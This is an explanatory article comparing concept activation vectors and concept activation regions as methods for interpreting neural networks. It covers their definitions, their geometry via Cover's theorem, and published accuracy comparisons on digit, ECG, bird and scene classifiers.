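# Do Concept Vectors and Concept Regions Give the Same Explanations of a Neural Network?

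## What concept vectors and concept regions are

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to their users. Its methods describe what a neural network has learned in terms of concepts people already have words for, such as stripes, wheels or scars on a retina. Much of the earlier work on image networks used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. These maps show where in a picture the network is sensitive, but viewers have to guess what it is sensitive to, and they guess badly. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge whether a picture or the caption printed on it had mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50%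 expected by chance.

The same paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), which represents a concept as a single direction in the network's internal space. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) proposed an alternative, the concept activation region (CAR), which represents the concept as a part of that space, usually one with a curved boundary. Both methods start from the same network and the same example pictures, but their definitions give some reason to doubt that they explain the network in the same way.

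### Activations and concept sets

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and turns that list into a new one, until the last layer produces a score for every class, a class being a label such as "zebra" or "lion". Pick any layer in the middle and the network falls into two parts. The bottom part, g, turns an input x into the list of numbers at that layer, and the top part, l, turns that list into the output:

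f(x) = l(g(x))

The list g(x) is the activation of x. If the layer has m neurons, the activation has m numbers, so we can treat each input, such as a photograph, as a point in m-dimensional space. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, m is the width times the height times the number of channels, so the space can have many thousands of dimensions. No axis is labeled with a concept such as "stripes", and the network typically wasn't trained with that label.

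The analyst therefore has to supply the concept through examples. A concept set consists of positive examples, which show the concept, and negative examples, which lack it. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes, and the examples can come from outside its training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. Crabbé and van der Schaar used 200 positive and 200 negative examples in their main experiments.

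A CAV depends on its negative examples. Kim and colleagues mostly used random photographs, some of which may well contain stripes, such as on a shirt. They also built "relative" CAVs, where the negatives for "striped" are pictures of dots and meshes. A classifier that separates stripes from dots may not learn the same thing as one that separates stripes from everything else. In a study of skin-cancer images, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024) found that the choice of negative set can substantially change a CAV's meaning. A fair comparison of CAVs and CARs therefore has to use the same concept set for both.

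### The concept activation vector

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect the positive and negative examples.
2. Run them all through the trained network and record their activations at one chosen layer. The network itself stays as it is.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the activations. This means finding a list of weights w and a number b such that w · h + b is above zero when h is the activation of a positive example and below zero when it is the activation of a negative one. (The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.)
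4. Keep w, scaled to length one. This is the CAV.

The points where w · h + b equals zero form a flat boundary through activation space, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing toward the side with the positive examples. Moving an activation along w raises the linear classifier's score for "striped". The concept vector is w alone, without b, which sets where the boundary sits along that direction.

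The definition calls for a boundary that separates the two sets without error. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues note, the classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy, and analysts use the resulting vector anyway. Analysts also compute the vector in different ways. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that penalises examples for lying on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, while logistic regression is also common. A third method skips the classifier and subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing saliency maps of concepts, computes its CAVs this way. A concept's CAV can therefore point in a different direction depending on which procedure the analyst uses.

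So far nothing connects the direction to what the network does with it. The top part of the network, l, comes in with the sensitivity. For an input x and a class k,

S(x) = w · ∇l_k(g(x))

Here l_k is the output for class k, and the gradient ∇l_k lists how fast that output changes as each number in the activation increases. S(x) is the rate at which the output changes when the activation moves very slightly in the direction of the CAV. For example, a layer with two neurons might have a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) for "striped". If the gradient of the zebra output for one photograph is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards "striped" raises the zebra output. But for another photograph the gradient might be (1, −1), which gives a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same move lowers the output.

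Papers differ in how they define l_k. Kim and colleagues use the logit, the raw class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Crabbé and van der Schaar restate the method with the predicted probability. The resulting sensitivities can differ in sign, since a step that raises the zebra logit a little and the horse logit a lot can lower the probability of "zebra". The difference is most visible just before the output, where each logit is often a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient of the logit is then the same for every input, so every photograph has the same sensitivity.

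The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") sums up a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of class examples with S(x) > 0) / (number of class examples)

A score near 1 means that the concept pushes nearly all the class's examples towards the class, a score near 0 that it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect. For a concrete case there is Captum's *Show cases Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)*, a tutorial for a software library of explanation tools. It takes 120 striped pictures, sets of 120 random ones, 50 photographs of zebras and GoogLeNet, a well-known image network. At one middle layer the score for stripes is 1.00 with one random set and 0.98 with another, so that in the second run 49 of the 50 zebras had a positive sensitivity. (The tutorial averages gradients over several points instead of taking a single one, a common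 refinement.)

The TCAV score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a barely positive sensitivity adds as much to the score as a huge one, and that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. A score of 1.00 therefore means that stripes affect the zebra output in the same direction every time, not that they affect it strongly.

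Any two sets of pictures will produce a boundary, and therefore a CAV, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a fresh batch of random negatives, and run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. If the test does not rule out an average score of 0.5, they discard the concept. They also halve the usual significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for testing two hypotheses. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but was discarded after the t-test.

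Later users have changed the test. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with those of "random CAVs", which they train to separate one random set from another. They keep the concept if Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gives a p-value below 0.01. This design seems better because it measures the score of a meaningless direction, whereas the original test assumed it was 0.5. In their experience, the measured score is often very close to 0.5 anyway. Neither test can show that a direction represents stripes rather than something that often appears with them, such as grass or hooves.

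Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors look for. For grade 1, the score was relatively high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more advanced stage, and the network did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

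### The concept activation region

Assuming that a flat boundary separates a concept's positive and negative examples is a strong assumption, because the network was not trained on the concept's labels. The positive examples may form several separate clusters, for instance if "striped" covers both tigers and zebras, and a single direction may not point towards all of them. Crabbé and van der Schaar use a weaker assumption, which they call concept smoothness. It requires that one can divide activation space into two parts, one where positive examples far outnumber negative ones and one where the reverse is true. Points that are close together in a densely populated area must also lie in the same part. The part with mostly positive examples is the concept activation region, which may have any shape and may consist of several separate pieces. A space that a flat boundary divides cleanly also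 meets these requirements, so the CAV's assumption is a special case.

To make "close together" exact, the method uses a kernel, a function κ that takes two points and returns a larger number the nearer they are. Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly use the Gaussian RBF kernel,

κ(h₁, h₂) = exp(−(γ‖h₁ − h₂‖)²)

where ‖h₁ − h₂‖ is the distance between the points. The kernel equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and γ sets how quickly. With it one can define the concept density at any point h:

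ρ(h) = (average of κ between h and the positive activations) − (average of κ between h and the negative activations)

If the average closeness of h is 0.6 to the positives and 0.1 to the negatives, the density is 0.5, and h lies in the region for stripes. A negative density means that h is closer on average to the negatives. A density near zero is ambiguous, because h could be about equally close to both sets or far from both.

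The obvious next move would be to define the region as all the points where the density is positive. That is workable, but every evaluation has to visit every example in the concept set. Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier with the same type of kernel instead. It gives each example a weight α, which is zero for examples that the boundary does not depend on, and adds a constant β. A point h belongs to the region if

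Σ α κ(h, positive activation) − Σ α κ(h, negative activation) + β > 0

with one sum over the positive examples and the other over the negatives. This looks like the density with unequal weights and a shifted threshold, and the two usually ought to agree about a point. They are still different functions. In the published experiments the classifier runs with the default settings of a standard software package, while the density gets a separately tuned value of γ, so a point near the edge can lie inside the region and have a negative density.

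The TCAR score sums up a class in the simplest possible way:

TCAR score = (number of class examples whose activations lie in the region) / (number of class examples)

If 47 of 50 zebra photographs fall in the "striped" region, the score is 0.94. We can also compare two concepts by dividing the number of examples in both regions by the number in at least one. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, this measure gives a high overlap between "loop" and "curvature", as one would hope.

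The TCAV and TCAR class scores both range from 0 to 1 for a pair such as stripes and zebras, but the same number means different things. A TCAV score of 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent influence on the class, whereas a TCAR score of 0.5 means that half the examples of the class show the concept. A TCAV score of 0 can mean that the concept counts against the class in every case, whereas a TCAR score of 0 means only that no example of the class shows the concept.

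The deeper difference is that the TCAR formula does not include l, the top part of the network. Replacing everything above the chosen layer with another network would leave every TCAR score the same, but could completely change the TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a network encodes a concept, which they measure by the accuracy of the concept classifier, and whether it uses the concept for its output, which they measure by the sensitivity. In these terms, TCAR measures encoding. It shows that the activations for zebras lie among those for striped things at some layer, but not whether the zebra output depends on that. This is a known limitation of probing, the practice of training small classifiers on a network's activations. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), repeats the standard warning that such a classifier may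 pick up a mere correlation between activation and concept, which the network does not use.

CARs also come with a way to trace a concept back to the input. Feature-importance methods normally give every input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the network's output. Crabbé and van der Schaar apply the same methods to the concept density, that is, to ρ(g(x)) instead of f(x). In a photograph of a zebra, the pixels of the animal's coat should then receive high values for "striped", and the sky should not. With methods that have a property called completeness, the values add up exactly:

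sum of importance values = ρ(g(x)) − baseline

One such method is Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty reference input to the real one. The reference input is an all-black image for the digits and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph for the birds, and the density at that input is the baseline. Features with positive values move the activation towards the concept, and those with negative values move it away.

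They use the density for this because the support vector classifier returns only 0 or 1 and so has no useful gradient. At first they kept only the examples to which the classifier had given some weight, but the importance values often vanished, probably because the RBF kernel falls off so fast that an activation far from all of those few examples has a density and gradient of almost zero. Using the full concept set solved the problem but required more computation, so they limited the sets to 250 examples on each side.

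As shorthand, CAV stands for flat boundaries and CAR for curved ones, but the two methods also differ in what their scores count. Crabbé and van der Schaar vary these two choices separately. In a study of prostate cancer records, they fit their regions with a linear kernel, which makes the boundary flat, and still compute TCAR scores. In an appendix, they use the gradient of the density, ∇ρ, as a "local" concept vector, which points from the current activation towards more of the concept. Replacing w with ∇ρ(g(x)) in the formula for S(x) gives a sensitivity that works with curved boundaries. When a TCAV score and a TCAR score disagree, the cause may therefore be the shape of the boundary, what the scores count, or both.

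### Predictions and explanations

A doctor who learns that a retinal model relies on the wrong sign of disease may stop trusting it or ask its developers to retrain it. That decision should depend on the model, not on which kind of boundary an analyst chose to fit. If the two methods give different answers about the same model, someone has to justify one of those answers before anyone acts on it.

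"Different answers" can mean different predictions or different explanations, and the literature measures these separately. Both methods contain a concept classifier, so one can compare their predictions by showing the two classifiers the same pictures and counting how often they give the same label, "striped" or "not striped". Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) do this in *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval*, with CAVs and CARs that they train on the same data. They call the share of matching labels the agreement, and they say that the specific explanations are not their focus. Comparing explanations means checking whether the TCAV and TCAR scores relate concepts to classes in the same way, for example whether a reader would conclude from both that stripes matter for zebras. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared these scores and reported cases in which the two suggest opposite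 conclusions about what a model has learned.

Two classifiers can give the same explanation while labeling many pictures differently, and they can give different explanations while labeling every picture the same. If two linear classifiers have the same w but a different b, their boundaries are parallel, and they disagree about every picture whose activation falls between them, which could be a large share of the total. Their TCAV scores are still identical, because the sensitivity doesn't depend on b. In the opposite case, a CAV and a CAR with a linear kernel have the same boundary, so they label every picture the same. All the zebras might lie on the striped side, which gives a TCAR score of 1, even though the network's zebra output hardly depends on stripes. If the sensitivities then scatter around zero, the TCAV score is near 0.5, and comparing the classifiers' labels on more pictures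 would not reveal this difference.

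## When a flat and a curved boundary must agree

Whether a CAV and a CAR label examples the same way depends first on where the positive and negative activations lie. Some arrangements guarantee agreement while others make it impossible, and we can work out much of this without training a network.

### Four animals

Crabbé and van der Schaar argue for concept regions using the example of a layer that represents tigers, zebras, lions and cows. To make the example numerical, suppose the layer has two neurons and each class has the same number of examples, which form a tight cluster.

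| Class | Activation | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

The clusters are at the corners of a square. A line can cut off any one corner, so flat boundaries are enough to recognise every class. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, and no line can separate them from the lions and cows. If a linear classifier gave both tigers and zebras a positive score, its score halfway between them, at (0, 0), would be the average of the two and so also positive. That point is also halfway between lions and cows, so giving both of them a negative score would require a negative score there. A line can classify at most three of the four clusters correctly, as x + y = 1 does by separating tigers from the rest.

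A curved region classifies all four clusters correctly. With an RBF kernel and γ = 0.5, a tiger's closeness is 1 to its own cluster, 0.14 to the zebras and 0.37 to each of the other two clusters. The concept density at the tigers is (1 + 0.14)/2 − (0.37 + 0.37)/2 = 0.20. By symmetry, it is also 0.20 at the zebras, and −0.20 at the lions and cows. The density is positive wherever the two coordinates have the same sign, so the region consists of two opposite quarters of the plane. The flat and curved classifiers differ only on the zebras, so they agree on 75% of the examples.

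A CAV may not reach even 75% accuracy, because the usual ways of computing one don't minimize the number of errors. The striped and unstriped activations both average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives a zero vector, which has no direction. Logistic regression also gives a zero vector. With real data, the CAV's direction would depend on chance differences in the sample.

Suppose the concept vector points toward the tigers, and the zebra output rises fastest in the direction (−1, −1). Every zebra then has a negative sensitivity, so the TCAV score of stripes for zebras is 0, while the TCAR score is 1.

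Adding a third neuron, whose activation is the product of the first two, moves tigers to (1, 1, 1), zebras to (−1, −1, 1), lions to (1, −1, −1) and cows to (−1, 1, −1). The striped animals now have a third coordinate of 1 and the others −1, so a flat boundary where that coordinate is zero separates them, and the CAV is (0, 0, 1). The flat and curved boundaries agree on every activation the layer can produce, because the RBF density around these four clusters is positive exactly where the product is positive. The animals and the concept are the same as before, so whether "stripes" needs a curved boundary depends on the layer.

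*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) showed that spheres, cones and other quadratic surfaces become flat boundaries once we add coordinates such as squares and products of the original ones. An RBF kernel has the same effect as adding infinitely many coordinates.

### Cover's theorem

How many dimensions does a flat boundary need? There are 2ᴺ ways to label N points as positive or negative. Cover's counting theorem gives the number of these labelings that a flat boundary can separate in d dimensions:

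C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The formula is exact when the points are in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line, in three dimensions that no four lie on a plane, and so on. For other sets of points it gives an upper limit. In his report, Cover credits the result to several earlier writers, going back to the geometer Schläfli.

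Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof for boundaries through the origin, and the same idea works for flat boundaries that need not pass through it. Suppose a flat boundary separates N points according to some labeling, and a new point is added. If a boundary that gives this labeling can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly can give the new point either label, so one labeling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point can have only one label. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labelings that double is the count for one dimension fewer. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

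For four points in the plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. In the animal example, the two missing labelings are "striped" and its reverse. A third dimension adds one more term, which raises the count to 16.

In general a flat boundary can separate every labeling of up to d + 1 points, and, as Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain, exactly half of the labelings of 2(d + 1) points. In large spaces the change is abrupt. Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept sets have 400 examples, for which the halfway mark is at 199 dimensions. At 180 dimensions a flat boundary can separate only about 3% of the labelings, and at 220 about 98%. The layers that people study are usually nowhere near this transition:

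| Dimensions | A layer of this size | Labelings of 400 points that a flat boundary separates | New points left ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | last hidden layer of Crabbé and van der Schaar's digit network | 6 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the total | 1.3% |
| 32 | the same layer of their heartbeat network | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷³ of the total | 8.7% |
| 768 | a common width for smaller language models | all | 100% |
| 2,048 | the same layer of their bird network | all | 100% |

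The last column uses another result from Cover's report. A new point is ambiguous if two boundaries both separate the training examples perfectly but give that point different labels. The percentages are averages over all the labelings that a flat boundary can separate. In 768 or 2,048 dimensions every new point is ambiguous, so its label also depends on how the boundary is fitted, for instance by placing it in the middle of the gap between the two sets. Cover left out the effect of the fitting procedure and any clustering of the points by category, both of which make real classifiers do better than the column suggests.

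So in such layers, success on the training examples shows very little. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers for 148 concepts in a late layer of ResNet50, a standard image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative examples for each. All 148 classifiers separated their training examples perfectly, but their accuracy on new pictures averaged 81%.

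Agreement, too, is worth measuring only on new examples. Keerthi and Lin point out in *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel* that an RBF kernel can separate any set of distinct points, whatever the dimension. In 2,048 dimensions, a CAV and a CAR can both fit 400 examples perfectly, and so agree on all of them, even if the labels are random.

The tiny numbers for 5 and 32 dimensions apply to random labels, and concept labels are not random, so a flat boundary may still fit a concept there. Reed and Marks note that a flat boundary can separate two well-separated clusters however many points they contain. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) extends Cover's count to points that come in groups, where separating the groups means separating the solid shapes their points span. If the groups are tight enough, each counts as roughly one point.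 The digit network has ten classes, and each digit either has a loop or doesn't, so "loop" is closer to a labeling of ten points than of 400. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary can produce 75% of all labelings of ten points in five dimensions. If a flat boundary fails in the five-dimensional layer, the failure therefore reflects how the digits are arranged or how far each digit's cluster spreads.

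General position is also a doubtful assumption. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that it usually fails for data with low-dimensional structure, and that the number of labelings a flat boundary can separate depends on how many dimensions the data span. If 400 activations in a layer of 2,048 neurons all lay in a flat 50-dimensional part of it, a flat boundary could separate only about 10⁻⁵⁶ of their labelings. A curved surface can span more dimensions than it has. In the layer with the product neuron, for example, the activations form a two-dimensional surface that spans three dimensions.

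Accuracy on new examples is much better evidence than accuracy in training, but a linear readout can achieve it even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden quantities through a network with random weights, and a linear readout recovered them almost perfectly with about 100 neurons. Recovery from a trained network was equally good, so they also measured how much of the variation in the activations the two quantities could account for. At 1,024 neurons, the quantities accounted for 99% of the variation in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random network, whose activations lay on a saddle-shaped surface. A flat boundary can evidently work well on a curved arrangement of activations, and its success doesn't mean that the concept is one of the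 layer's main directions.

### Arrangements that favour agreement

A flat boundary can separate the training examples if and only if the smallest shape without dents that contains all the positive activations does not overlap the smallest such shape that contains all the negative ones. For the striped animals, these shapes are the two diagonals of the square, which cross in the middle, so no flat boundary can separate the examples.

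Two compact clusters some distance apart pass this test easily. If they also have the same spread in every direction, a flat boundary halfway between them is the best possible, and a curved classifier with enough data should end up close to it. Even a large difference in spread can have little effect. Suppose there is only one dimension, so that a flat boundary is a single cut, and equal numbers of positives and negatives follow bell curves. The positives are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the negatives on 4 with a standard deviation of 3. The most accurate region for the concept is the interval from −2.7 to 1.7, because the negatives' wider curve is also the higher one below −2.7. The best flat classifier cuts only at 1.7, so it differs from the interval only below −2.7, where less than 1% of the examples fall.

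If the centre of the negatives also moves to 0, they enclose the positives. The best region then runs from −1.6 to 1.6, but the flat classifier can still make only one cut, so disagreement rises to 18%. A concept such as "medium-sized" could look like this, with small things on one side and large things on the other. Disagreement is also high when the concept is scattered over several clusters with negatives in between, as in the animal example. Scattering alone doesn't cause the problem, because one line could separate both tigers and zebras from the negatives if they were at neighbouring corners of the square.

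The settings of the curved classifier matter too. When the kernel is very wide (a small γ), all the examples look nearly equally close, and we can replace the kernel by an approximation:

κ(h, h′) ≈ 1 − γ²‖h‖² − γ²‖h′‖² + 2γ² h · h′

The weights in the support vector classifier's sum add up to zero when those of the negative examples are given a minus sign. The first two terms are the same for every training example h′, so they cancel. The third does not depend on the new point h, so it only shifts the threshold. Only the last term remains, and it is linear in h, so the boundary is flat.

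Keerthi and Lin prove that the RBF classifier approaches the linear one in this way, but only if the penalty for misplaced examples grows with the square of the kernel's width. If the penalty is fixed, the linear part vanishes as the kernel widens, and the classifier assigns everything to the larger set (the proofs assume sets of unequal size). A very narrow kernel with a high penalty produces a small region around each example of the smaller set and assigns the rest of the space to the larger one. These small regions would agree poorly with any flat boundary. Ikeda (2006), in *Effects of Kernel Function on Nu Support Vector Machines in Extreme Cases*, finds the same linear limit for a variant of the classifier.

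The concept density behaves similarly. As the kernel widens, its gradient comes to point from the average negative activation to the average positive one, which is the direction of a CAV computed by subtraction. The four animals are an exception because the two averages coincide, so the linear term vanishes. The small curved term that remains then determines the sign, and the density labels all four clusters correctly at any kernel width.

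A large margin, or wide empty gap between the two sets, also makes agreement more likely. Any two boundaries that stay inside the gap give the same label to everything outside it, whatever their shapes. More generally, if two classifiers each get 98% of the examples right, they must agree on at least 96%. Only the labels are guaranteed to match, and CAVs can still point in noticeably different directions when the gap is wide.

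### Rotating and shifting activation space

Crabbé and van der Schaar also offer a theoretical argument for regions. An isometry is a change that preserves the distance between every two points, such as a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Suppose we apply an isometry to the activations at some layer and undo it before the next layer. The network's output is the same for every input, so one might want its explanations to stay the same too. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that CAR explanations do stay the same, provided the kernel is radial, meaning that it depends only on the distance between two points, as the RBF kernel does.

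The distances don't change, so the kernel values don't either. The concept density depends only on kernel values, so it stays the same for every input. The support vector classifier's weights α solve an optimisation problem that depends on the activations only through the kernel values between training examples. The solution is therefore unchanged, and so is the constant β, which follows from it. As a result, the labels of all examples and the TCAR scores of all classes stay the same.

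An ordinary linear support vector classifier also has this property, at least for its labels, even though the theorem doesn't cover the linear classifiers used for CAVs. The theorem doesn't apply because their kernel, h · h′, is not radial. A rotation about the origin leaves it unchanged, but a shift by t changes it to (h + t) · (h′ + t). The labels still stay the same because every flat boundary before the change has a matching one after it. If the activations rotate, w rotates with them, and if they shift by t, the offset b changes by −w · t to compensate. The matching boundary gives every example the same score as before, and w keeps its length, so the new boundary is just as good a solution as the original. In terms of the weights α, the extra terms from t cancel because the weights sum to zero, just as they did for the wide kernel.

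TCAV scores also stay the same, because the gradient of the class output rotates together with w, which leaves their dot product, the sensitivity, unchanged. The theorem does distinguish radial kernels from others such as the polynomial kernel (1 + h · h′)², for which a shift can change the fitted boundary and therefore the labels.

A shift can ruin a linear classifier that has no offset, because its boundary has to pass through the origin. Crabbé and van der Schaar fit their CAVs with stochastic gradient descent, which improves the boundary in small steps and stops once progress is slow, and a large shift may change where it stops. Both problems come from particular fitting procedures, so an analyst can avoid them without giving up flat boundaries.

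Rescaling a neuron's activation can change the answers of both methods. Suppose the positive example is at (0, 2), the negative example is at (1, 0), and a new activation is at (0, 0). Both a linear and an RBF support vector classifier give the new activation the label of the nearer example, which is the negative one. If the second neuron's activation is divided by 4, the positive example moves to (0, 0.5) and becomes the nearer one, so both classifiers, trained on the rescaled examples, label the new activation positive. In many networks, a developer could make this change without affecting any output, by dividing the weights into the neuron by 4 and multiplying the weights out of it by 4.

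## Which method identifies concepts more accurately

Curved boundaries can be more accurate than flat ones, but only experiments can show how often they are in real networks. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that CARs recognise concepts in new examples more accurately than CAVs do. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, fitted both to a different network and found average differences in accuracy of about one percentage point or less. The two studies used different concepts, layers and fitting procedures, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

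### Digits, heartbeats and birds

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the methods on three networks. The first recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and its concepts are "loop", "vertical line", "horizontal line" and "curvature". The second classifies heartbeats in electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings as normal or abnormal. Its concepts are four types of abnormal beat, including a catch-all "unknown" type. The third is Inception-V3, an image network that they retrained to identify 200 bird species. Its 112 concepts include wing colour and overall size.

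For each concept, at several layers, the researchers drew 200 positive and 200 negative examples from the network's training data and fitted a linear classifier and an RBF support vector classifier. They then tested both on 100 new examples, half of them positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the digits and heartbeats, they repeated this ten times with fresh examples. Some types of heartbeat are rare (fusion beats make up 0.7% of the training data), so they added synthetic beats made by blending similar real ones.

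CARs were more accurate than CAVs for all eight digit and heartbeat concepts, and for the bird concepts overall. Their lead was largest in the last layers. The results appear as box plots, so there are few exact figures. At the last hidden layer of Inception-V3, CARs averaged 93% accuracy, but the text gives no matching figure for CAVs.

The researchers repeated the bird experiment on ResNet-50. At its last hidden layer, CARs averaged 89% and CAVs 87%, each give or take 1 point. This gap of two pictures in a hundred is not much larger than the stated uncertainty. The researchers note that it is smaller than the gap for Inception-V3, which suggests that CAVs averaged about 91% at most on that network. Both classifiers were tested on the same 112 concepts, so comparing them concept by concept would have given a more precise answer, but the paper contains no such comparison.

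The paper includes a permutation test, which refits each classifier on shuffled labels to measure how accurate it would be by chance. Nearly all the classifiers passed, except for some at two earlier layers of the bird network. But the test only compares each classifier with chance, so a CAV and a CAR can both pass easily even if one is more accurate.

### Other explanations for the gap

The two classifiers differed in how they were fitted as well as in the shape of their boundaries. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the CAVs by stochastic gradient descent, stopping after 1,000 passes through the examples or once the improvement fell below 0.001. For the CARs they used a standard solver, which gets very close to the best solution for its settings. Gradient descent is also sensitive to the scale of the activations, whereas the software's default for the RBF kernel adjusts the kernel's width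 to their spread. A CAV could therefore do badly even when a good flat boundary exists.

This matters most for the birds, because the last hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions, so some flat boundary always fits the 400 training examples. If CAVs do worse on new bird pictures, the fitted boundary must be in a worse place, and its position depends partly on the fitting procedure.

Fitting a linear support vector classifier with the same solver as the curved one would isolate the effect of shape. Crabbé and van der Schaar used that solver for flat boundaries in their prostate cancer study, where the concepts were the five grades of the disease. At a layer of 100 neurons, these boundaries recognised the grades in new patients with 90–100% accuracy. That is impressive for the middle grades, which have milder cases on one side and more severe ones on the other. But the study had no curved boundaries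 for comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap elsewhere comes from gradient descent.

Tuning is a less likely explanation. The CARs used default settings, and when the researchers searched for a better kernel, kernel width and error penalty for the bird concepts, average accuracy stayed at 93%. However, they chose the size of the concept sets based on CARs, whose accuracy on the digits stopped improving beyond about 200 positive and 200 negative examples. CAVs may need a different number.

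The choice of concepts could matter more. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts associated with the network's classes, because a network is likely to have learned those. For MNIST, they assigned concepts by digit, so every 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 counts as having a loop, even a 2 written without one. Every 1, 4 and 7 counts as having a vertical line, and the other seven digits count as having curvature. "Vertical line" and "curvature" therefore split the digits into the same two groups with opposite labels, so the four MNIST concepts amount to only three.

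If each digit forms its own cluster, "loop" is a union of five clusters, and the other five are its negatives. A curved boundary can then help, as it did with the striped animals. Many bird concepts are similar to "loop" in this way, since many species share a feature such as a white breast. The heartbeat network has only two classes, and each concept covers one part of the abnormal class. A concept's negatives can be normal beats or other abnormal beats, so they may also lie on several sides of the positives.

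The experiment gives good evidence that CARs do better on concepts made up of whole classes, but less evidence about concepts that vary within a class, such as pen stroke thickness.

### Toasters, bedrooms and skyscrapers

Dalal and colleagues used support vector machines for both methods, with a linear kernel for CAVs and an RBF kernel for CARs. This removes the difference between gradient descent and a standard solver. Their main aim was to label individual neurons, and the comparison of CAVs and CARs was a by-product. They trained ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, to sort photographs from ADE20K into ten kinds of scene, such as bedroom, highway and skyscraper, and studied a late layer with 64 neurons.

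The concepts came from three sources:

- Concept Induction compares the images that strongly activate a neuron with those that barely do. It uses logical reasoning over about two million Wikipedia categories to find one that fits the first group but not the second.
- CLIP-Dissect matches each neuron to one of 20,000 common English words, with the help of CLIP, a model that links images and text.
- GPT-4, a language model, received lists of the objects in the two groups of images, with a request for what set the first group apart.

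For each concept, the researchers collected up to 200 pictures from Google Images and added pictures without the concept. They fitted the classifiers to the network's activations for 80% of the pictures and tested them on the rest.

| Source | Concepts | Mean accuracy, CAV | Mean accuracy, CAR | CAV better | CAR better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 69 | 91.54% | 91.50% | about 30 | about 29 | 10 |
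| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 91.60% | 92.59% | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 87.57% | 88.87% | 4 | 14 | 3 |

For the Concept Induction concepts, the two methods' mean accuracies are practically identical. The median accuracy is slightly higher for CARs (93.1% against 92.3%), so which method is ahead depends on whether one compares means or medians. For concepts from the other two sources, CARs lead by about 1 percentage point.

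GPT-4 mostly suggested broad scenes, while Concept Induction mostly produced objects such as "toaster" and "saucepan". CARs did especially well compared with CAVs on "outdoor urban scene" (82% to 73%) and "kitchen scene" (86% to 80%). An outdoor urban scene can be a street, a highway, a building façade or a skyscraper, which are separate classes for this network, so the concept is a union of clusters, like "loop". This fits the idea that CARs help when a concept covers several classes, but the evidence is thin. If CAVs and CARs were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, and this is the most uneven of three splits. There are also exceptions, such as "cityscape", where CAVs were ahead by 97% to 94%.

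The two methods differ much more in accuracy on individual concepts than on average, and either one can be more accurate. For "interstate", a CLIP-Dissect concept, the CAV was 85.4% accurate and the CAR 92.7%. For "spatula and nuts", a combined concept from Concept Induction, the CAV was 90.6% accurate and the CAR 81.3%. Across the 69 single concepts from Concept Induction, the two accuracies for each concept differ by about 2.4 percentage points on average, although the methods' mean accuracies differ by only 0.04 points.

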